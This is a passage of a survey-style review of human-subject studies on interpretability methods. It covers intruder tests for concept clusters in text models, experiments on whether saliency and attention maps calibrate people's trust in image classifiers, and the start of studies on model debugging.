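The intruder test gives raters a question with a right answer. Chang and colleagues introduced it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which group words by the documents they occur in. Raters saw five prominent words from a topic mixed with one that did not belong, and had to pick out the intruder. In "violin, cello, tariff, flute, harp, drum", "tariff" is easy to spot. If the topic's words have no clear connection, raters can only guess, and will be right one time in six. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that were better at predicting unseen documents could have topics that made less sense to people, so the standard automatic score was a poor substitute for testing topics with human raters.

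Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) applied the test to image networks. Their algorithm cuts photographs into segments, clusters the segments by the activations they cause, and shows each cluster as a set of image patches. Graziani and colleagues point out that the result depends on how well the algorithm segments the images, and that good segmentation is not guaranteed for medical images.

Raters' generosity affects an intruder test less than a yes-or-no question, but the test's difficulty depends on the intruder as well as the cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues gave eight people four questions each, with intruders from another cluster that started from the same neuron. All 32 answers were correct, but an intruder such as an apple among sports pitches is easy to spot.

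*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier that has to make its prediction from 20 learned concepts, each of which responds to certain passages. During training, a language model summarises the passages for each concept, and another uses the summary to highlight matching words in new texts. To favour concepts that are easy to put into words, training penalises those whose own highlights differ from the second model's.

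Sun and colleagues recruited 42 people on Prolific to compare ECO-Concept with three other methods on seven datasets. Participants saw four texts with highlighted passages and picked the one that did not belong, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Three people answered each question, which gives 60 answers for each method on each dataset. A separate group of 24 predicted a classifier's output on two of the datasets, with and without explanations.

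| | ECO-Concept | Cockatiel | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, all seven datasets | 81% | 73% | 59% | 57% | |
| Found the intruder, beer reviews | 75% | 63% | 48% | 50% | |
| Predicted the output, beer reviews | 98% | 97% | 83% | 95% | 81% |
| Found the intruder, news articles | 90% | 77% | 68% | 75% | |
| Predicted the output, news articles | 87% | 83% | 78% | 78% | 71% |

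ECO-Concept came first in the intruder test on every dataset, although on two it beat Cockatiel by only one answer out of 60. Across all seven datasets, its 8-point lead is probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 14, if all answers are independent).

It is less certain what the intruder scores measure. On film reviews, a language model found a clear meaning in only 35% of Cockatiel's concepts. If people always found the intruder for those concepts and guessed for the rest, they would be right 51% of the time, but they were right 83% of the time. The language model may have been too strict, or people may have relied on a shared tone or format that is hard to sum up as a concept. People can find the intruder using any visible resemblance among the other texts, whether or not it has anything to do with why the algorithm grouped them.

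The same participants also rated each concept on consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility, and ECO-Concept got the highest ratings. But the participants saw a summary beside each concept, and ECO-Concept trains its concepts to be easy for a language model to summarise, so the ratings partly measure whether that training worked.

### Coherent clusters and what the model uses

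In Sun and colleagues' results, explanations with low coherence could still help people predict the output. People found ProtoTEx's intruders on beer reviews only half the time, yet with its explanations they predicted the output 95% of the time. One likely reason is that the display also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so a participant could add up the contributions and ignore the concepts. Participants had also already classified the same texts without an explanation, so some of the improvement may come from a second reading. On the two prediction tasks, ECO-Concept led Cockatiel by one and two answers out of 60.

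Conversely, people can readily understand a cluster that plays no part in the output. One of Dalvi and colleagues' clusters groups mothers, aunts and grannies with housekeepers, maids and nannies, even in sentences with no reference to gender. The cluster is coherent and looks like evidence of bias, but finding out whether BERT's predictions depend on it requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

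*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) combined a test of this kind with a rater study. The paper's method, LACOAT, clusters a model's activations on its training data. For a new sentence, it finds the words that contributed most to the prediction and uses a simple classifier to assign each one to a cluster. People see the cluster as a word cloud or a few sample sentences, along with a short description by ChatGPT of what the cluster and the input have in common.

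Four annotators judged 50 examples, knowing what the model had predicted. These are the majority answers:

| | Model was right (28) | Model was wrong (22) |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster is related to the input | 28 | 20 |
| The cluster helps explain the prediction | 27 | 17 |
| ChatGPT's text helps explain the prediction | 16 | 1 |

The clusters seemed helpful in most cases, even when the model was wrong, but the written text was helpful almost only when the model was right. For wrong predictions, the text mostly said that the cluster and the input had no clear relation, and annotators usually marked this as neutral. Yu and colleagues point out that a user who wants to catch mistakes could treat such a message as a warning. Asking whether an explanation helps someone understand a prediction can therefore undervalue an explanation that would help them reject it. The answers are also self-reports,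 and nobody tested whether the clusters made annotators better at predicting or detecting anything.

In a second comparison, annotators scored three methods on 100 examples, from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful): LACOAT, Cockatiel and a method that highlights important words. LACOAT scored as well as or better than both of the others on 89% of examples. This figure counts ties in LACOAT's favour, so it would have been 100% if an annotator had given all three methods the same score on every example. LACOAT also showed clusters from three layers of the model, while the other methods showed results from only one.

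To test whether the model uses a cluster, Yu and colleagues averaged the cluster's activations and subtracted this average from the last-layer activation that represents the whole sentence. On film reviews, this changed 44% of the language model RoBERTa's predictions and reduced its accuracy from 96% to 56%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size changed 0.14% of predictions.

This is much stronger evidence than a rating, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the theme people see. By the last layer, 380 of RoBERTa's 400 clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one sentiment, so subtracting a cluster's average mostly removes the evidence for that sentiment. The average is also likely to resemble the sentence's own activation, so subtracting it would probably leave little of that activation. Subtracting a random vector does neither, so it is a weak control. If a last-layer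 cluster contains reviews that praise the acting, the result would be much the same whether the model had relied on the acting or on the praise.

### Guessing a model's output from a word cloud

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of two clusterings. Its method learns a codebook of 400 vectors, which start as the centres of ordinary clusters. It replaces a word's activation at one layer with a nearby vector from the codebook, and trains a second network to reconstruct the activations of a later layer from the result. During training, it picks at random among the five nearest vectors, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook stays in use. Afterwards, words that map to the same vector form a cluster. These clusters are meant to capture what the model carries forward from one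 layer to the next.

The rater study used 19 sentences from film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. For each sentence, an algorithm found the word that contributed most to the prediction. Fourteen annotators then saw a word cloud of the cluster that contained this word, without the sentence, the model's prediction or the true label. They guessed the model's output from the cloud and rated their confidence. Garg and colleagues compared their method with LACOAT's clustering:

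| | Clustering | Codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's output | 54.14% | 78.20% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.59 | 0.864 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 5.98 | 8.44 |

The annotators agreed moderately well on the sentiment they saw in the ordinary clusters' clouds, but that sentiment matched the model's output only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement between annotators is therefore poor evidence that a cloud reflects the model.

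### How much 19 sentences can show

If all 14 annotators judged all 19 sentences, each method received 266 answers. The reported percentages fit 208 and 144 correct guesses out of 266 for the two methods, but they also fit 104 and 72 out of 133, which would mean that each annotator saw only half of the clouds. The confidence ratings suggest that 266 is right, because the paper gives the clustering average as 5.981, which 133 whole-number ratings can't produce but 266 can.

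The 266 answers are not independent, so the 95% confidence interval for the codebook's 78% is wider than the 73% to 83% or so that independent answers would give. A kappa of 0.864 means that two annotators gave the same answer to a cloud about 93% of the time, if they said positive and negative about equally often. Because the 14 annotators almost always agreed, their combined answers add little to what one person would have said, and the effective sample size is closer to 19.

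When the results are counted by sentence, the codebook's clouds pointed to the right output for about 15 of 19 sentences (interval roughly 54% to 94%), and the clustering clouds did so for about 10. Even if the codebook did better on five sentences and worse on none, a difference that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 16 times. The improvement is probably real, given its size, but the 24-point figure is unreliable.

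Garg and colleagues defend the sample size in an appendix. They argue that reading word clouds is tiring, so more material could make the answers less reliable, and that the LACOAT study was also small, with 50 sentences and four annotators. They also cite the kappa of 0.864 as strong statistical evidence of reliability. The kappa is evidence that another group of annotators would read these 19 clouds in the same way, but not that another 19 sentences would give a similar result, and having many annotators per sentence doesn't help with that. Using three annotators and 90 sentences would have required about the same number of answers and given a much more precise estimate.

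Finally, they argue that language models had judged the method on a wider range of models and datasets. These judges rated how plausibly each cluster supported the prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), but did not have to guess the output. The codebook averaged 1.89 and clustering 1.68, both below "fair".

### The model's verdict and its reasons

About half of the 19 predictions were wrong. This was a good precaution, because otherwise a cloud that reflected only the sentence's true sentiment would have scored well. Garg and colleagues conclude that annotators can recover the model's output even when it is wrong, and that the clouds therefore reflect the model's internal logic. The overall score of 78% doesn't establish this, because annotators could have reached it by identifying the model's output for all ten sentences it classified correctly and only about five of the other nine, which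 is close to guessing.

One of the paper's examples suggests how a cloud could help explain a mistake. The model classified a review as negative even though it praised two actors for their impersonations of other stars. The cloud contained "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped". A developer could reasonably suspect that the model treats any mention of imitation as criticism, and could test this with new sentences.

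Most clouds may be less informative. For a sentence that calls the acting "superb", the cloud contains "outstanding", "fantastic" and "magnificent". Anyone can guess from these that the model's output was positive, but they could probably have guessed it from "superb" alone. The algorithm chose that word because it contributed most to the prediction. The study had no condition in which annotators saw only the chosen word or a list of thesaurus synonyms for it, so we can't tell how much the cluster added. The choice of word can't explain the whole result, because the clustering clouds were for the same words and did much worse.

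The codebook's advantage may come from how it sorts words. In RoBERTa, it assigns "entertainment" to one vector in a negative review and to a different one in a positive review. Of the words that map to the first vector, 91% come from negative reviews, and 97% of those that map to the second come from positive ones. By the layers that Garg and colleagues studied, the model's representation of a word already encodes much of the sentiment from the rest of the sentence, and the clusters reflect this. A cloud can then help people predict the model's output, but it doesn't show how the model reached it, such as whether it relied on the plot, the acting or a spurious cue.

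The rater study also doesn't test the paper's main idea, that looking across two layers gives better clusters than looking at one. Garg and colleagues built a single-layer version of the codebook but did not show its clouds to the annotators. In a test of what the model's activations depend on, the two versions did almost equally well for RoBERTa on film reviews.

That test removes a cluster's direction from the activation that represents the sentence, then measures how accurately a small separate classifier can still predict the sentiment. Accuracy fell from 88% to 6% with both the cross-layer and single-layer codebooks. Removing the directions of other in-use codebook vectors left accuracy at 62%. This is a much better control than removing a random vector, and it shows that the chosen direction matters more than most.

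But 6% accuracy on a two-way choice is far below the 50% that guessing would give. Anyone who reversed the classifier's answers would be right 94% of the time, so the removal reversed the sentiment signal in the activation rather than erasing it. The classifier was a new one trained for the test, so its mistakes show that the direction is closely tied to sentiment, but not that RoBERTa itself uses the cluster to decide.

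## Attention and saliency maps tested for accuracy and trust

A saliency or attention map concerns one particular output, so unlike a word cloud or a feature visualisation, it can help people decide whether to believe that output. Researchers often say that their heatmaps will build trust. Experiments have tested this claim, but their results are hard to compare because they measure "trust" in at least four different ways.

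### What the studies mean by trust

Stated ratings are the loosest measurement. In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) report a "user trust" test in which 40 people ranked four heatmaps by how reasonably each explained how a network had detected an object. Participants were not asked whether they trusted the network, so the test measured how plausible they found the heatmaps.

In other studies, people choose between two models, or researchers record whether people accept a model's answer. Accepting an answer is closer to what happens in practice, but more acceptance is not always better. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted the classifier less after they saw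 the heatmaps.

Calibrated trust takes account of whether the model deserves to be believed. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, split it into two parts. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct outputs that a person expects to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its wrong outputs that the person expects to be wrong. They combine the two into a score called reliance. A simple difference carries the same information:

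trust gap = share of correct outputs trusted − share of wrong outputs trusted

The gap is zero for someone who trusts every prediction, trusts none or flips a coin, and 100 percentage points for someone who can always tell right predictions from wrong ones. Accuracy is less informative, because someone who trusts every prediction from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time.

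### Grad-CAM's two tests

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM with crowdworkers in the 2017 paper that introduced it. They mainly tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map. This keeps the crisp outlines from Guided Backpropagation only in the areas that Grad-CAM highlights.

In one test, each photograph contained two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person. Workers saw a visualisation for one of the two classes and had to identify the class. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds Grad-CAM to Guided Backpropagation, and 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%. The low score for Guided Backpropagation fits what Nie and colleagues found a year later, that its maps barely change from one class to another.

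The other test measured trust by having workers compare visualisations from two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, for photographs that both had classified correctly. Workers rated which classifier seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

Workers picked the better classifier with both methods, but the score for Guided Backpropagation calls for caution. Its maps look much like edge drawings of the photograph, so workers may have favoured VGG-16 because its maps looked cleaner. Workers could also do well on the test by assuming that the model with the more sensible-looking maps is better, which will not always be true.

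Later tests of the same kind had weaker results. Zhao and Chan showed people heatmaps from two object detectors of different quality. People preferred the better detector's maps in 38.2% of responses and the worse detector's in 28.6%, and saw no difference in the rest. Akula and Zhu asked people to rate three classifiers that had all made the same correct prediction. People shown heatmaps from any of five methods, including Grad-CAM, told the classifiers apart no better than people given no explanation, who had no basis for judging.

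### Predicting whether an answer is right

In visual question answering, a network answers questions about a photograph. Many such networks use attention, which researchers can display as a map of the parts of the photograph that carried the most weight. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, asked crowdworkers to predict whether a network would answer correctly. Workers were right 57.18% of the time when they saw only the photograph and the question, and 56.87% of the time when they also saw an attention map.

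Each group gave at least 3,000 answers. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the maps would run from about −2.8 to 2.1 percentage points. The true interval is wider because five people judged each question, but a large benefit is still unlikely.

Ray and colleagues also found a likely reason. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the photograph relevant to the question. To test whether this was a sound rule, the researchers compared the network's attention with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the network was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. The map shows only where the network attends, and the network can still misidentify what is there. In one example, the map highlighted the truck in a photograph, but when asked what kind of truck it was,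 the network answered "pickup" for a dump truck.

The researchers then added an error map. To make it, they trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the areas that contributed to a prediction of failure. Two groups saw error maps, each with a different improved attention map. The table shows trust gaps calculated from the published accuracies.

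| | Correct answers trusted | Wrong answers trusted | Trust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0% | 50.7% | 13.3 |
| Ordinary attention map | 63.2% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| Most helpful attention head, with error map | 59.5% | 39.6% | 20.0 |
| Attention trained to resemble people's, with error map | 65.2% | 44.9% | 20.3 |

Error maps made people more suspicious of wrong answers and, with the second kind of attention map, did not make them more suspicious of correct ones. The abstract reports the improvement as 30%, but overall accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, to 60%. The second network could predict failures with 70% accuracy by itself, so people would probably have done better if the researchers had told them its prediction.

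Another test in the same paper resembles the punctuation example from Jacovi and Goldberg. The researchers made contrived maps that highlight the centre of the photograph when the second network predicts success, and random areas when it predicts failure. These maps scored 14.51 on the researchers' automatic measure of helpfulness, compared with 7.71 for the best real combination of maps, even though they give no information about how the first network reached its answer.

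*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported more encouraging results from 90 participants in six groups. Five groups saw explanations, which included attention maps, outlined objects, text, or a mixture. One of these groups could also redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed. All five predicted whether the network would answer correctly more accurately than the group without explanations, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions that the network got wrong.

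Everyone worked for up to an hour, but the group without explanations completed about 275 trials per person, compared with 56 for the group that saw every kind of explanation. The faster group may have been tired or careless, but it also had far more feedback to learn from, because participants learned the correct answer after every trial. The significance tests pooled more than 10,000 trials even though each group had only 15 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

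### Heatmaps against confidence scores and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with simpler kinds of help. Their 320 participants saw a photograph, the label that an image classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and then accepted or rejected the label. One group saw nothing more. Each of the other four groups also saw one of these:

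- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best preserve the classifier's score
- a salient-object map, which a separate network makes by marking the most eye-catching object
- the three training photographs from the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly (nearest neighbours)

The salient-object map works as a placebo, since it looks like an explanation but takes no account of the classifier. The experiment used everyday ImageNet photographs for half of the participants and photographs of dog breeds for the other half. These are the average accuracies:

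| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the placebo, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than the confidence score alone. The researchers conclude that visual explanations hurt people's accuracy on dogs, but the drop of about one point with Grad-CAM could be due to chance.

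These percentages are for an artificial mix of photographs. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to fool the classifier. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group in the dog study.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for the ordinary mix of photographs, in which most labels are right. As a baseline, they had a program accept a label whenever the classifier's confidence was above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the program was right 80.8% of the time, and people with only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time. People with heatmaps did 2 to 4 points better than people without them. However, so did people who saw the placebo, so the improvement doesn't show that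 people learned anything about the classifier from the heatmaps.

On ordinary dog photographs, nearest neighbours came first with 82.9%, although they had been second to last in the artificial mix. One likely reason is that people who saw any explanation except the placebo tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when most are wrong. The choice of photographs can therefore make the same display look useful or harmful, and it affects a trust gap less than an accuracy figure.

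Nearest neighbours also have an advantage in some cases. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, whereas a heatmap would only have marked the bird. But with two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours looked so much like the photograph that people accepted the wrong label.

The researchers then checked whether viewers made more accurate decisions when a heatmap matched the object's position better. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy had correlations of between 0.15 and 0.22 with three automatic scores of this match. For the other combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Some heatmaps had as few as two viewers, so noise probably weakened these correlations.

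Experts' results were not much different. Five machine-learning researchers using Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, slightly below the crowdworkers' average, and six using nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time. With so few people, chance could explain the difference.

### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told crowdworkers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three algorithms. Heatmaps should help with this task if they reveal how a classifier goes wrong.

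In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed these problems by using the same 200 photographs in both conditions and a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them.

Workers did well without heatmaps because four of the options were random labels. For a mislabelled photograph, they could often answer correctly by choosing the option that looked most like the object. The heatmaps seem to have drawn people away from this strategy. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% without heatmaps to 66% with them when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things. It fell from 59% to 41% when the background had caused the error, for example when the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" with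 no curtain visible. Heatmaps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had relied on one part of an object or had picked the wrong object in the scene, but these gains were not significant.

The experiment shows that adding heatmaps to a task can make people worse at it, but because workers saw all five together, it does not show that any one heatmap is harmful.

### Where maps helped

Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heatmaps helped slightly in a harder test. Their 64 participants had to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each one, they studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's results. Half also saw heatmaps for these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the new photograph, so participants had to generalise from the examples.

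Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference of 5.6 percentage points amounts to less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11 points. Participants were equally confident with and without heatmaps.

The improvement seems to have come from photographs that the network got wrong. With heatmaps, participants were right on 43.8% of the animals that the network missed and 49.2% of its false alarms. Judging from the averages for all participants, people without heatmaps scored about 30% and 45%. Both groups scored about 79% when the network correctly detected an animal. Even so, people overestimated the network, predicting success in 67.3% of cases, although it succeeded in only 42.9%.

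Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features named were ones a heatmap can point to, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that people learned which features matter. But people could have just described what the heatmaps highlighted, and nobody tested whether the network depended on legs or ears. People who saw heatmaps also mentioned background and colour less often, though a network may rely on these too.

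Part of the difficulty may be that one heatmap leaves out too much. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 squares and searched for small sets of squares that kept a classifier at 90% or more of its original confidence. For about 80% of photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. Many photographs had several such sets. In a photograph of a goldfinch, for example, quite different parts could each be sufficient, which an ordinary heatmap would not show.

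One alternative to a standard saliency map is a diagram that starts with several regions of a photograph, each sufficient for a confident classification, and shows how the classifier's confidence falls as squares within them are covered. In a study, 100 participants saw two partly covered copies of a photograph and chose the one they thought the classifier would score higher. They were right significantly more often with the diagram than with standard saliency maps. The diagram has an advantage on this task because it already shows how the classifier scores partly covered photographs.

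Zhao and Chan reported a much larger effect for object detection. A detector finds every object in a scene, so an explanation has to show which object it is about. Grad-CAM does this poorly because it highlights every person in a crowd at once. ODAM measures how each position in the network's internal grid affected one particular detection, so its heatmap usually covers one person.

In one test, people looked at a crowd scene with a heatmap, drew a box around the person they thought the network had detected, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A marker then checked the boxes without knowing which method had made the heatmap.

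| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | D-RISE | ODAM | ODAM with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person | 14.2% | 18.8% | 60.7% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| Average confidence | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Only ten raters judged each method, but chance could not explain a difference this large. Confidence also rose and fell with accuracy, so raters knew when a heatmap was uninformative. No one was tested without a heatmap, but scenes in this dataset contain about 23 people on average, so guessing would rarely succeed.

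This worked because the question was about location, which is what a heatmap shows. The maps in the earlier studies gave little help with questions about whether a model's output was correct or what had led to it.

### Belief in wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues designed HIVE to measure both people's belief in a model and their ability to tell when it is right. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each, 950 people in total. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers that produce explanations as they classify. BagNet scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it actually used for a class. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to patches from training photographs. ProtoTree does similar matching in a series of yes-or-no steps.

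In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and picked the correct class. Having participants compare four explanations was meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to accept whatever one has been told. To keep participants from relying on prior knowledge, the researchers hid the class names and used bird species for many of the studies, since few participants could identify a species without help.

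| | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Trust gap (points) | Correct class picked, model right | Correct class picked, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% | |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% | |
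| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, nobody did the agreement task without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the belief came from the explanations. Some people may assume that a computer is usually right. In the study by Ray and colleagues, people without a map trusted about half of the network's wrong answers.

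Grad-CAM on birds had the highest score in the distinction task and one of the smallest trust gaps. In a further question, participants had to pick the class that the model had predicted. They were right 69.2% of the time when the model was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong, both far above the 25% expected from guessing. People could tell from the heatmaps which class the model favoured, which helps to explain the Grad-CAM results. They could use this to find the correct class when the model was right, but it misled them when the model was wrong.

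BagNet's heatmaps explain its predictions faithfully but were of limited use to participants. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most activation, so participants only had to find the reddest of four heatmaps. For birds, they identified the prediction 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the leading classes were apparently too similar to compare by eye.

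The matching in ProtoTree also made little sense to people. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked correlated at only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. A practice test showed that most participants understood how a decision tree works, so confusion about the format was probably not the cause.

Even so, participants valued explanations. They said a model without explanations would need to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. Their ratings of how well they understood a method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 (3 meant fair and 4 meant good) after they saw their scores. Several said they had expected to do better.

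### Maps that left trust unchanged

Akula and Zhu did not find that heatmaps had this appeal. They assigned 180 psychology students to nine groups, eight of which saw explanations of a bird classifier's predictions, while the ninth saw only the predictions. Five of the explanation methods produced heatmaps, including Grad-CAM and LIME. The other three gave other information, such as how much a named concept like stripes affected the prediction, or what change to the photograph would have changed the prediction.

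After getting to know the classifier, students predicted where it would succeed and fail. Justified positive trust, justified negative trust and reliance were no different with heatmaps than without explanations. Explanations using concepts and counterfactual changes did significantly better than heatmaps. Students rated the usefulness of heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

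The title is too strong for this evidence. All five methods are saliency methods, so the experiment didn't test attention weights. With about 20 students in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the paper gives no figures for trust or reliance from which to estimate how large a missed benefit could be. The conclusion about calibrated trust agrees with Ray and colleagues' finding that ordinary attention maps made people no better at anticipating mistakes. It fits less well with Alipour and colleagues' finding that explanations did help participants anticipate mistakes.

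In other studies, explanations did change people's behaviour but did not always improve their judgement. Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps and nearest neighbours tended to make people agree with wrong labels for adversarial photographs of dogs. They also cite work on text by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers whether or not they were correct. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words raised people's trust in predictions even when the highlighting was random.

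These results are compatible with those of Akula and Zhu, because acceptance and calibrated trust can change independently. If an explanation makes people accept 10% more of a model's correct answers and 10% more of its wrong ones, they trust the model more but are no better at spotting its mistakes. Similarly, Kares and colleagues found that the choice of heatmap affected people's accuracy estimates but not their stated trust.

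### The same map drawn three ways

All of these experiments tested an algorithm together with a way of drawing its results. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) kept the algorithm fixed and varied the drawing. They showed Grad-CAM's output for a set of photographs to 90 people in three groups of 30. One group saw a mask that hid everything below a threshold, another saw contour lines, and the third saw a heatmap.

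In each trial, people looked at nine versions of the same map with different display settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and selected every version that captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that matched the object only partly, because people would probably agree about very good and very bad maps whatever the display settings.

When the overlap between map and object was small, the drawing style made little difference to how many versions people accepted. As the overlap grew, people accepted more versions, and the number rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. In the fitted model, raising the overlap from 0.1 to 0.5 added about 3.2 accepted heatmaps but only 1.7 masks. A likely reason is that people can discount the faint edges of a heatmap, while a mask shows every area above the threshold as equally important.

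People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, accepting an average of 3.6 versions out of nine compared with 2.4. This preference was stronger for heatmaps and contours than for masks. Mohseni and colleagues had found similar leniency towards excess coverage in their raters.

People preferred a higher threshold, which trims the map, when it spilled over the edge of the object, and a lower one when it covered too little of the object. A designer can therefore make a map look better aligned by adjusting the threshold, without changing the network or the saliency algorithm.

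Participants judged the match with an object, so the study doesn't show whether drawing style affects how well people predict a model's behaviour. But appearance had already influenced the studies that did test people's predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose their algorithm partly because people in a pilot study preferred its outlines to LIME's patches, and Nguyen and colleagues dropped three algorithms whose heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful.

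## Experiments on whether visualisations improve decisions in model development

Model developers have to choose between candidate versions, find out why one fails, and decide whether the model is good enough to release. Crowdworkers mostly gained little from heatmaps when judging single predictions, but developers know more about neural networks and make different decisions.

Barez and colleagues have a version of their utility formula for this setting, called debugging utility, which counts fixed errors instead of correct predictions:

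debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

A visualisation's debugging utility is the change it makes to the probability that developers fix an error. If they fix 50% of errors with a heatmap and 40% without one, its utility is 10 percentage points. The value is negative if the heatmap leads them to the wrong cause. Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to identify the cause of an error and recording their speed and accuracy, or asking them to propose a fix and then testing it. They warn that differences in participants' expertise can distort the results.

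The main experiments test whether people can pick the better model, predict what a model will do, reject a faulty model or identify a model's fault, but not whether they can repair the model.

### Choosing the better of two models

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave two tasks to 42 people with some machine-learning experience. The first was model selection. The researchers trained two copies of a small image classifier to detect buses and trains, one of them with correct labels. In the other's training data, the "bus or train" class contained only photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so it became a car detector.

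Participants studied 32 photographs with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions. Twelve asked which model was more likely to classify a particular photograph correctly. The other three asked which model a company should use at a station, for example if it most wanted to avoid false alarms.

In the second task, counterfactual simulation, participants saw a photograph, the correctly trained model's prediction for it, and a copy with a blurred rectangle covering 36% of the image. They had to say whether the blurring would change the prediction. The blur represented bad weather or a worn camera. Participants answered 12 questions, again after seeing 32 examples.

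Im and colleagues randomly assigned participants to seven groups of five to seven people. One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or an "oracle". SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the photograph. For each kind of map, one group saw the maps only with the examples, and another saw them with both the examples and the questions.

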